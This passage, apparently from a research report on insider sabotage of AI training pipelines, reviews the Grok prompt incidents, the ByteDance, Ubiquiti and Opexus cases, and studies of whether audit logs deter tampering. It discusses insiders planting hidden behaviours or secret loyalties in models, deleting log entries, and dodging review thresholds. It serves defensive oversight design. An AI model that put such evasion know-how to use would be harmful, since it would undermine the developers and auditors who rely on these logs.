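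The repository xAI published does not prove which prompt Grok is running. If the repository contains a prompt with the hash 7b02 while Grok's servers use one with the hash e94d, Git's checks still pass, because 7b02 is the correct hash of the published prompt and nothing in the repository refers to e94d. Users see only Grok's replies, which don't include a hash of the prompt that produced them.

Something like this seems to have happened within two months. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and the explanation given was a prompt that included the words "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison searched the history of the published prompts for this text and did not find it. He concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand and recommended automatic updates whenever a new prompt goes live.

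Automatic updates would be a clear improvement. If an employee had used the normal release process at 3:15 in the morning, the change would have been published automatically, and users puzzled by Grok's replies could have found the cause themselves. But an employee who could write directly to the servers could still bypass the update. To prevent that, the servers would have to refuse any prompt whose hash isn't in the public log, much as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. Outsiders would also need evidence that the servers apply this rule, such as a signed statement from protected hardware.

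Users can ask Grok to print its prompt and compare the answer with the repository. This sometimes works because xAI says it deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected. But a model can omit or invent lines, and prompts may differ between users, so a match would prove little, though a mismatch would still be a reason to ask questions.

The repository also does not reliably record who changed what. Git lets the person who saves a change enter any name and date, and the account that uploads a prompt may belong to someone who only copies it from an internal system. Grok's answers also depend on its weights and the search results it reads, which the repository does not contain.

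### The accusation against a ByteDance intern

The ByteDance case concerns training itself, but the public facts are much less certain. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accuses a former doctoral intern of altering code to disrupt its model training. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), a Reuters story, names him as Tian Keyu.

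The story became public through rumours on Chinese social media in October 2024, according to Chen's report in the *South China Morning Post*. ByteDance then confirmed that it had dismissed an intern, as Rogelberg (2024) reports in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*. That article's headline puts the damage at $10 million, but the figure may not be reliable. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* notes that the company rejected rumours of losses in the millions of dollars involving thousands of graphics processors.

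Most of the detail comes from ByteDance's side of a lawsuit, as reported in TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The table separates ByteDance's allegations from what it has confirmed about its own actions.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 | Confirmed by ByteDance |
| He tampered with code in June and July 2024 | Alleged by ByteDance |
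| He did so because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources | Alleged by ByteDance |
| The tampering affected one research project and no official projects | ByteDance's account |
| The losses ran to millions of dollars | Rumour, which ByteDance denies |
| A Beijing court accepted the lawsuit | Confirmed, but not a finding against him |

ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that the Haidian District People's Court accepted the suit, which means only that the court agreed to hear it. There seems to be no public report of a judgment. Until there is one, outsiders can't weigh the evidence that links the code changes to Tian.

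ByteDance says he altered code, so a pipeline log that covered only datasets and settings would have missed that change. The alleged sabotage also disrupted training, which people waiting for a model tend to notice, whereas an insider who wanted to plant a hidden behaviour would need the run to go smoothly.

No later accusation of this kind against an employee of an AI developer is as well known. During the eleven-month gap at Anthropic, an internal setting switched off both a filter and the log of its alerts. This was apparently a mistake, but a saboteur might have wanted the same effects. Without a record of who changed the setting and why, outsiders would find it very hard to tell a mistake from sabotage.

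### A developer who changed how long the logs lasted

Nickolas Sharp's case ended in a conviction, so the main facts are no longer in dispute. Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, an American maker of wireless equipment, and had credentials for the company's Amazon cloud and GitHub accounts. In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, he used his access to download gigabytes of confidential data.

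According to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of his sentence, he altered log retention policies and other files to conceal this. With a one-day retention period, for example, the system would have automatically deleted the entries from a December night long before an investigation began in January. An outside anchor could have revealed that entries were missing, but could not have restored them.

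Sharp also used a virtual private network (VPN), a service that replaces a user's internet address with its own. When he pleaded guilty, the U.S. Department of Justice explained that his home connection came back after an outage and exposed his real address while he was still downloading data. At least one record of that address must have survived his changes to the logs.

Sharp was identified partly by luck. Without the outage, the surviving entries would have shown a VPN address and valid credentials, and the search for a culprit would probably have taken longer. The outage helped because there was a record that Sharp hadn't managed to purge. A developer can deliberately preserve such a record by keeping a second copy of the log under separate administration.

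Sharp was also on the team that Ubiquiti assigned to repair the damage. While on that team, he tried to extort money from the company, and Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) puts the demand at $1.9 million. His place on the team is perhaps the most worrying detail of the case for a training pipeline. A developer that discovered the 02:10 edit would naturally ask the engineers who know the dataset best to investigate, and Engineer 17 could easily be one of them. The reviewers of a log should include somebody who had no access to the system at the time.

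Sharp pleaded guilty to intentionally damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and making false statements to investigators. He claimed the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill". The judge rejected this and sentenced him to six years in prison.

### The brothers who deleted 96 databases

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for Opexus, which provides software to more than 45 US federal agencies. Both had served prison time for computer crimes after pleading guilty in 2015. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) reports that officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a banking agency, learned of their criminal records and warned Opexus that the two were insider threats.

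Opexus fired the brothers Muneeb and Sohaib in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that the company locked Sohaib out of its systems but forgot to lock out Muneeb. Within six minutes, Muneeb had begun blocking other users and deleting data. Over the next few hours, about 96 databases were deleted, many of which held case files and public requests for government records.

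About a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, Muneeb allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear system logs. This allegation comes from the indictment, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* summarises. The indictment also describes the brothers discussing how to clean out their house before a search, and their company laptops were wiped before they returned them. Prosecutors accuse the brothers of destroying evidence, but they don't claim in this announcement or the one after Sohaib's trial that anyone cleared the logs.

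The two men must have come under suspicion quickly, because they had been fired minutes before the deletions, but the records provided the detail. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated for Opexus and found that Muneeb had used his company laptop to reach a tax database, block others from connecting to it and delete a database belonging to another agency. Investigators must also have had a time for each event, because they placed the question about logs one minute after a deletion. Wiping the laptops evidently didn't remove all of this evidence. The question may have survived in the AI provider's records or on another device, where an Opexus administrator could not have purged it.

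Dividing responsibility between the brothers was harder. The indictment alleges that Muneeb deleted the databases, while the U.S. Department of Justice's post-trial release, *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, attributes the deletions to both. If Sohaib had already lost his access, the server logs would presumably contain only Muneeb's credentials, and prosecutors would have needed other evidence that the two acted together. They had a statement of facts that Sohaib signed along with a plea agreement on 15 April 2026, before backing out halfway through the hearing, according to the opinion in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *United States of America v. Sohaib Akhter* (2026). The judge ruled on 1 May that prosecutors could use the statement at trial. Similarly, if an insider persuades a colleague to edit a dataset, the log will contain only the colleague's name.

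The case is not over:

- **Muneeb** pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. Sims reports that he later wrote to the court from prison to try to withdraw the plea.
- **Sohaib** was found guilty by a jury on 7 May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. He faces up to 21 years in prison.

The court first scheduled Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September 2026. *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, a U.S. Department of Justice case page last updated on 10 July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 without specifying which brother it is for.

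The records that helped convict Sohaib didn't restore what the agencies had lost. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reports that some agencies permanently lost all the requests for records they had received between 14 and 18 February. This suggests their last usable backup was four days old.

### Larger collections of sabotage cases

Two prosecutions are too few to show how often insiders target logs. The best-known larger collection is a 2005 study by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT centre and the US Secret Service, which covers 49 cases of insider sabotage. In most of them, the organisation noticed a problem only when a system malfunctioned or stopped working. System logs were the most common means of identifying the person responsible.

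This fits the cases above and is encouraging about logs, but it may overstate how well they work. The collection includes only offenders whom investigators identified, so it leaves out insiders who removed the logs and got away with it.

Counting only solved cases can greatly understate how often insiders remove logs. Suppose 100 insiders sabotage their employers and half of them remove the logs first. Investigators identify 40 of the 50 who left the logs alone, but only 5 of the 50 who removed them. A researcher who collects the 45 solved cases will find that 11% of offenders removed logs, when the true share is 50%.

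### Changes that nobody noticed

The AI cases have the same problem. Each of the five incidents had a feature that made it hard to miss, and a similar incident without that feature might have gone unnoticed.

| Case | What made it hard to miss | A quieter version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Users could read the new line in the prompt | The same bias, taught through preference data |
| Grok, May 2025 | Replies had nothing to do with the questions | A slant that appears only in questions about South Africa |
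| ByteDance (alleged) | The tampering disrupted training | A run that finishes normally with one behaviour added |
| Ubiquiti | The thief demanded $1.9 million | Copying the data and asking for nothing |
| Opexus | About 96 databases disappeared | Altering a few records in one database |

The quieter versions may be very rare or very common, and we can't tell which from the known cases. The next table compares two invented industries. In each, people notice 90% of the 20 conspicuous changes, but the industries differ in how many quiet changes they have and how often people notice them.

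| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous changes noticed | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Quiet changes noticed | 4 of 80 | 4 of 800 |
| Known cases | 22 | 22 |
| All unauthorised changes | 100 | 820 |

An outsider who sees only the 22 known cases can't tell A from B. Secret loyalties are designed to go unnoticed, so the lack of a known case at an AI developer is very weak evidence that none exists.

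A change that somebody notices must also become public before it can enter the record. xAI explained itself after users had spread the replies widely on X, and ByteDance confirmed the dismissal about two months after it happened, under pressure from rumours. The Sharp and Akhter cases became public through prosecutions. A developer that found a suspicious edit in its own log, reversed it and dismissed the engineer would have little reason to tell anyone. Because the cases that logs catch early are the most likely to stay private, public cases probably understate how often logs work, and the Grok incidents don't show that internal logs never catch anything.

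Estimating the rate of bad changes requires examining changes that nobody suspects. An auditor could draw 300 past changes at random and investigate each one fully, including who asked for it and what the data contained. If all 300 were legitimate, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of changes were bad, provided the investigation would have recognised a bad one. This is still a weak guarantee for a busy pipeline, since the engineer in the running example needed only one night, and at 500 changes a day a rate just below 1% would allow almost five bad changes daily.

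## Experiments and surveys on whether expected review deters insiders

An audit log could deter staff from making some bad changes if they expect a reviewer to read their entries. No published study seems to have tested this on the staff of AI developers. The evidence comes from other workplaces, such as village road projects, call centres, restaurants and a hospital, and much of it concerns petty, often-repeated misconduct.

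### The expected penalty for one bad change

Economists often treat deterrence as a calculation. An insider compares what they would gain from an act with the penalty they can expect:

`expected penalty = P(captured) × P(reviewed) × P(recognised) × P(attributed) × sanction`

Suppose the log captures 90% of bad changes, and reviewers read 40% of those, recognise 30% of the bad changes they read, and trace 90% of the recognised ones to the right person. Then about 9.7% of bad changes lead to a penalty. An engineer who would lose $1 million in future earnings if penalised faces an expected penalty of about $97,000, which is less than a $200,000 bribe.

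These numbers are invented, and the one for review is generous. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of entries has a 40% chance of seeing at least one bad change only if there are ten of them.

| Situation | Captured | Reviewed | Recognised | Attributed | Chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 9.7% |
| Insiders can secretly delete half the entries | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.9% |
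| Capture and attribution are perfect | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 12% |
| Reviewers read twice as many changes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 19% |
| They also recognise twice as many | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 39% |

Tamper evidence protects capture and attribution, because an insider can no longer remove an entry or change the name in it without being detected. But even a perfect log can't raise the chance of a penalty above 12% in this example, because reviewers miss most bad changes. A developer that already has a decent log would gain much more from better review.

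Insiders act on their estimates of these probabilities, and those estimates may be wrong. If engineers think nobody reads the log, it will not deter them, however good it is.

Deterrence also depends on how many times someone acts. Someone who takes a 9.7% risk of a penalty ten times has a 64% chance of at least one penalty, if the risks are independent. The engineer in the running example needs only one night to plant a dataset, so deterrence should work less well on that engineer than on someone who pilfers habitually.

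### Announced audits of village roads

The best experiment on whether expected review deters insiders is about corruption. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In a randomly chosen set of subdistricts, officials learned before construction began that auditors were certain to come. Olken randomised whole subdistricts because officials who heard about audits in nearby villages might have become more careful too.

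To measure theft, he sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. His team also surveyed local prices and wages. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material always gets lost, so he built four short test roads to find out how much.

About 28% of the reported spending was missing in villages without the announcement and about 19% in villages with it. Olken puts the average effect at about eight percentage points, or roughly 30% of the missing money. The evidence is solid but not overwhelming, because the simplest comparison for the roads alone just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one version of the analysis gives a drop of only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. Including related works such as culverts and retaining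 walls gives statistically stronger estimates of close to nine points.

Auditors visited some of the villages during construction and again afterwards, and visited the others only after the engineers had taken their measurements. The two groups had similar amounts of missing money. Olken concludes that the threat of an audit, rather than anything the auditors did once they arrived, reduced theft. This is the most encouraging result for using a log of pipeline changes as a deterrent, because it shows that expecting review can change behaviour before the review takes place.

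Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most of these problems were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or missing receipts. Villages with worse paperwork tended to have more money missing, but a missing receipt doesn't prove theft. Similarly, an empty approval field in a pipeline log gives a reviewer good reason to ask questions, but the engineer can answer that they forgot.

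Punishment also mattered. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, so the main threat was embarrassment when the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken's estimates imply that only about 6% of the money would be missing in those villages.

Olken also tested monitoring by ordinary villagers. Handing out hundreds of invitations raised attendance at the meetings where officials accounted for the money by about 40%, but it didn't measurably reduce the total amount missing. It did reduce missing wages, probably because villagers had a personal stake in being paid but could leave it to others to check materials such as gravel. This supports giving each dataset a named maintainer instead of opening the log to everyone and hoping that someone reads it. Anonymous comment forms reduced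 theft only when schools handed them out, bypassing the village government. An AI developer's staff may likewise need a way to report suspicious changes without going through their managers.

### Call-centre workers who cheated when monitoring fell

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues experimentally varied how closely an American telemarketing company monitored its staff. The 768 employees (a figure from MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*) phoned people to ask for donations, and some reported donations that nobody had promised.

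As the deterrence model predicts, a significant fraction of employees cheated more when the company checked less, but many others did not. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, those who cheated more tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring.

The average effect of expected review can hide large differences between people. If 80 of 100 engineers would never tamper with a dataset, review can deter only the other 20, and a survey of the whole team may provide little information about them.

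### Restaurant staff under new software

Some field evidence is not experimental. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) examined 392 American restaurants that adopted software for detecting theft by servers. In the most common fraud, a server moves a drink that one customer has already paid for to the bill of a new customer who ordered the same thing, then keeps the extra payment. The software flagged blatant cases in a weekly report to managers.

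The vendor installed the software in restaurants at different times, on its own schedule, which seems to have had little to do with how much theft a restaurant had. The researchers could therefore compare restaurants that had the software with those still waiting for it. The vendor also ran the detection program on old transactions, which revealed thefts that happened before managers could see any reports.

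In a draft by Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), identifiable theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The drop grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, though the researchers caution that they could not observe every restaurant for all three months. Most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour rather than from turnover.

Weekly revenue also rose by almost $3,000, or about 7%. That is hard to explain if servers who knew what the software flagged had only switched to frauds it couldn't detect, which would have reduced recorded theft but not actual theft. Pierce and colleagues suggest that servers worked harder on sales to replace the lost income, or that the software stopped much more theft than it identified.

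Few managers fired anyone, because replacing waiters was expensive and direct accusations caused resentment. Most instead announced the software or let word of it spread. Visible monitoring with mild consequences was apparently enough to reduce petty theft, but it might not deter an engineer who has been offered a large bribe.

### Hospital staff who received an email the same night

The study with the setting closest to audit logging is *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022), conducted at an American academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, a monitoring system flagged 444 employees for opening patient records without permission. On the night they were flagged, 219 of them received an email saying that the system had identified them and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received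 no email.

During the trial, 4 of the 219 (2%) committed another violation, compared with 90 of the 225 (40%). The second group committed 326 further violations.

In both groups, the system had recorded the first violation, recognised it as a violation and identified who committed it. The only planned difference was that one group was told about it. A log that works perfectly may therefore have little effect on behaviour if nobody contacts the people it records.

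It is unclear whether employees were randomly assigned to get an email. Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomised in their title but write that the employees were "randomly selected". MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes it as randomised. The paper's methods section also contains a stray sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs. It is safest to treat the trial as nonrandomised, though small differences between the groups would not easily explain the gap between 2% and 40%. The registry names the monitoring company Protenus as the lead sponsor, and Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article* identifies one of the three researchers as the company's chief executive.

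The trial also provides no evidence about first offences, because everyone in it had already committed one. The participants were not much like saboteurs either. Of the 326 repeat violations, 313 involved the same patient as before, which suggests that staff were checking on somebody they knew. Some may not have realised that this was forbidden until the email arrived. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, but staff who got the email could reasonably have expected punishment if they continued.

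### Asking people what they would do

The field studies changed several beliefs at once, so they can't show which one mattered. In a factorial survey, researchers can separate these beliefs by independently varying the details of a short scenario and asking people how likely they would be to break the rule.

In *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2013) used this method to study insiders who look at data they shouldn't. They identified four features of a computer system that can make people feel accountable. Three are whether users can be identified, whether they know about the logging and whether they expect someone to evaluate what they did.

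In a later study, *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts* (2015), the same researchers, Vance, Lowry and Eggett, showed pictures of a real records system's screens to more than 300 people who used the system every day. The pictures included different reminders of accountability, which lowered people's stated intentions to break the access policy.

Vance and colleagues distinguish deterrence, which relies on fear of a penalty, from accountability, which relies on the expectation of having to explain oneself, though they acknowledge that the two overlap. This suggests a simple measure for training pipelines. The screen for editing a dataset could show the engineer's name and a note that a named colleague will read the change in the morning.

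Eargle, Vance and Lowry argue that the influence of such a note depends on how morally serious a violation seems and how impulsive the person is.

D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta surveyed computer users at eight companies in 2009 and found that the expected severity of sanctions was more strongly linked to lower intentions to misuse systems than their expected certainty. Olken's village results suggest that both matter. In the deterrence model the two are multiplied, so raising one has little effect if the other is close to zero. A company would therefore deter few insiders if it threatened dismissal but never read its log, or if it read every entry but never acted on any of them.

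A 2019 meta-analysis of research on sanctions and security policies, by Trang and Brendel, found that sanctions had an overall effect on rule-breaking and that deterrence theory predicted rule-breaking better in malicious contexts. This is some reason to think the theory applies to deliberate tampering as well as to carelessness.

However, these surveys measure stated intentions rather than conduct. Respondents gain nothing from the imagined violation and risk nothing by promising to behave. Many people also want to look honest, and a real saboteur has a strong reason to give the reassuring answer. Differences between versions of a scenario are more trustworthy than the absolute answers, since the wish to look good should affect all versions about equally. But the reminders are much more noticeable in a survey than they would be to an engineer who has already made a thousand edits.

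### When monitoring makes people behave worse

Some researchers think monitoring can increase rule-breaking. *Stripped of Agency*, a 2023 paper by Thiel and colleagues, reports that monitored employees in the United States were more likely than unmonitored ones to admit to things like taking unapproved breaks and working slowly on purpose. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because employers may monitor more closely where rule-breaking is already common. But the researchers also ran an experiment in which all participants had a chance to cheat, and those told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more than the others.

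They attribute this to surveillance weakening people's sense of responsibility for their own behaviour. If somebody else is watching for wrongdoing, people see preventing it as the watcher's job. Similarly, someone who approves training changes and knows that a reviewer will read the log tomorrow may look less carefully at 200 new records today.

Monitoring can also damage morale. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, a field experiment with more than 80 call-centre workers, starts from the concern that strict enforcement can make people less productive, and tests pay schemes instead. Paying workers according to how they ranked against each other raised productivity but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues. An AI developer that makes its teams compete for computing power might therefore encourage sabotage that its log then has to deter.

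Restaurant servers stole less and sold more after the monitoring software was installed, and customers' tips rose slightly. The hospital's warnings were followed by far fewer violations. These field results don't support a general claim that monitoring backfires. Both cases involved feedback about specific misconduct rather than constant observation of how people work.

Perceived fairness may account for part of the difference. Thiel and colleagues found that monitoring did less harm when employees thought their employer treated them fairly, and the employees who cheated in Nagin and colleagues' study tended to think theirs treated them unfairly. A log of changes to datasets, settings and code should seem fairer than software that records keystrokes, particularly if it also covers the chief executive's changes. This is a guess, since nobody appears to have compared the two at an AI developer.

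### Moving to a route that nobody logs

People who expect review of one kind of misconduct may switch to another. In Olken's audited villages, relatives of local government officials became about 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points. Overall, about 30% of surveyed households had such work. The auditors checked records and construction but not family ties.

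Olken suggests that officials may have turned to nepotism because stealing had become riskier, or may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work when auditors were coming. Even if the hiring was corrupt, it was probably less profitable than stealing, so the audits still seem to have helped.

Displacement doesn't always happen. Pierce and colleagues cite one study in which teachers didn't slack off in other ways when their employer monitored their attendance, and another in which extra policing in some neighbourhoods didn't push crime into others.

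An insider at an AI developer has several alternatives to editing a logged dataset. In this invented example, a developer improves its review of dataset edits and leaves everything else alone:

| Route | Chance of a penalty before | Chance of a penalty after |
|---|---|---|
| Add records to the dataset | 10% | 39% |
| Loosen a scoring script | 6% | 6% |
| Replace a data filter | 4% | 4% |
| Swap the finished weights | 2% | 2% |

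The improvement would affect an engineer who has access only to the dataset, but not an insider who could use any of the four methods, because that insider would already have preferred to swap the weights. For an engineer with access to both the dataset and the scoring scripts, the lowest available risk remains 6%.

A developer should therefore spend its next hour of review on the least protected route that still gives an insider what they want. Pushing the insider towards another route, such as loosening a scoring script, is still progress if that route produces only a crude change that ordinary tests would catch.

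### Insiders who don't fear the usual penalty

*Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes insiders who cause harm unintentionally, those who intend it and those who wait for an opportunity. Fear of a penalty can do little to prevent honest mistakes, though a reminder might help. People who wait for an opportunity are probably the easiest to deter, because a credible chance of review removes the opportunity.

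Someone who has already decided to act is harder to deter, especially if they are about to leave. Gelman and colleagues cite the security company DTEX's figure that 15% of departing employees stole sensitive intellectual property. The threat of dismissal means little to a person who has another job lined up, as Nickolas Sharp hoped to have, or who has just been fired, like the Akhter brothers. The developer could review every change an employee made in their last weeks, and remove access before telling someone that they have lost their job.

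A recruit backed by a foreign state differs in almost every term of the model. The state can supply records that look harmless, which lowers the chance of recognition, and it can offer money or a new life abroad, which weakens the sanction. It might also threaten the recruit's family, which would add a penalty for refusing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for what developers should disclose, lists whether employees have a confidential way to report being targeted. For a coerced engineer, such a channel could matter more than the threat of punishment. The proposal also covers security tests that simulate insiders working with a nation-state's intelligence service.

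Executives may control the sanction, so the model must also include the chance that the company punishes the person the evidence points to. The next table uses the model's starting values for capture (0.9) and review (0.4), and invented values for the rest.

| Insider | Recognised | Attributed | Punished | Chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 9.7% |
| Engineer with a state's help | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.6% |
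| Executive who orders an engineer to act | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| Engineer who obeys that executive | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.9% |

Reviewers are unlikely to trace a change to the executive who ordered it, because the log has no record of a spoken order. The executive can also protect both themselves and the person who carried out the order from punishment.

But most executives need someone else to edit datasets for them. If an outside reviewer could read the log and report to the board or a regulator, the executive could no longer promise to protect the engineer, whose risk would go back up from 1.9% towards 9.7%. An engineer who expects to explain the change to an outsider has a reason to refuse, or at least to ask for the order in writing. Olken's results are consistent with this, since the audits worked best where voters, whom the village head didn't control, could punish him soon afterwards.

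Even so, a 10% risk may not stop a determined person who gets one chance to influence a model that millions of people will use. None of the field studies involved stakes like that. Deterrence can reduce the number of people who try, but the developer also needs controls that prevent such a person from making the change.

### Announcing the review and hiding the rules

Monitoring can't deter people who don't know about it, though it may still catch them. The officials in Olken's study heard about their audits at a meeting and then received a letter from the audit agency. Most of the restaurant managers let their staff find out about the software, and the hospital told its staff directly by email. Telling people about monitoring is known in security as "deterrence communications". According to *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what AI safety can learn from personnel security, some organisations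 use it to make would-be insiders feel vulnerable to detection and to discourage bad actors from joining.

Some employers are legally required to tell staff about monitoring. Gelman and colleagues report that New York requires advance notice of electronic monitoring. A law Maine enacted in 2026 requires employers to tell staff what kind of monitoring they do, what data they collect and why, and to disclose the monitoring in job interviews.

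Telling staff how review works, and not just that it exists, can weaken deterrence. If the engineer knows that reviewers read every edit of more than 500 records but only a random 5% of the rest, adding 200 records carries a 5% chance of review instead of 40%, and the chance of a penalty drops from 9.7% to 1.2%.

It could safely tell staff that:

- the log covers changes by everyone, including administrators and executives;
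- people outside the company hold its log heads, so nobody can quietly rewrite old entries;
- reviewers read some changes at random and follow up on them.

It should not disclose the thresholds, the choice of random samples or any known gaps in coverage. Staff will work out some of this from experience, which is a reason to change the thresholds from time to time.

The announcement also has to be believable. Before the main round of audits, Olken had auditors visit one village in each chosen subdistrict during construction, mainly to show that the threat was real. A developer could similarly have reviewers send a few short questions every day about ordinary changes. Someone with a good reason for a change could answer "Why did you add these 200 records last night?" in a minute. The hospital sent its emails the same night, and a question that arrived six weeks later would probably have less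 effect.

These questions need some restraint, because engineers who get ten pointless queries a day will stop taking them seriously.

Questions can also tip off a guilty person. If the 02:10 edit looks like sabotage rather than sloppiness, investigators should first make sure an outside party holds a log head covering the entry, that copies of the data and the log are safe, and that job 8812 has stopped. After that, it matters much less whether the engineer knows about the investigation.
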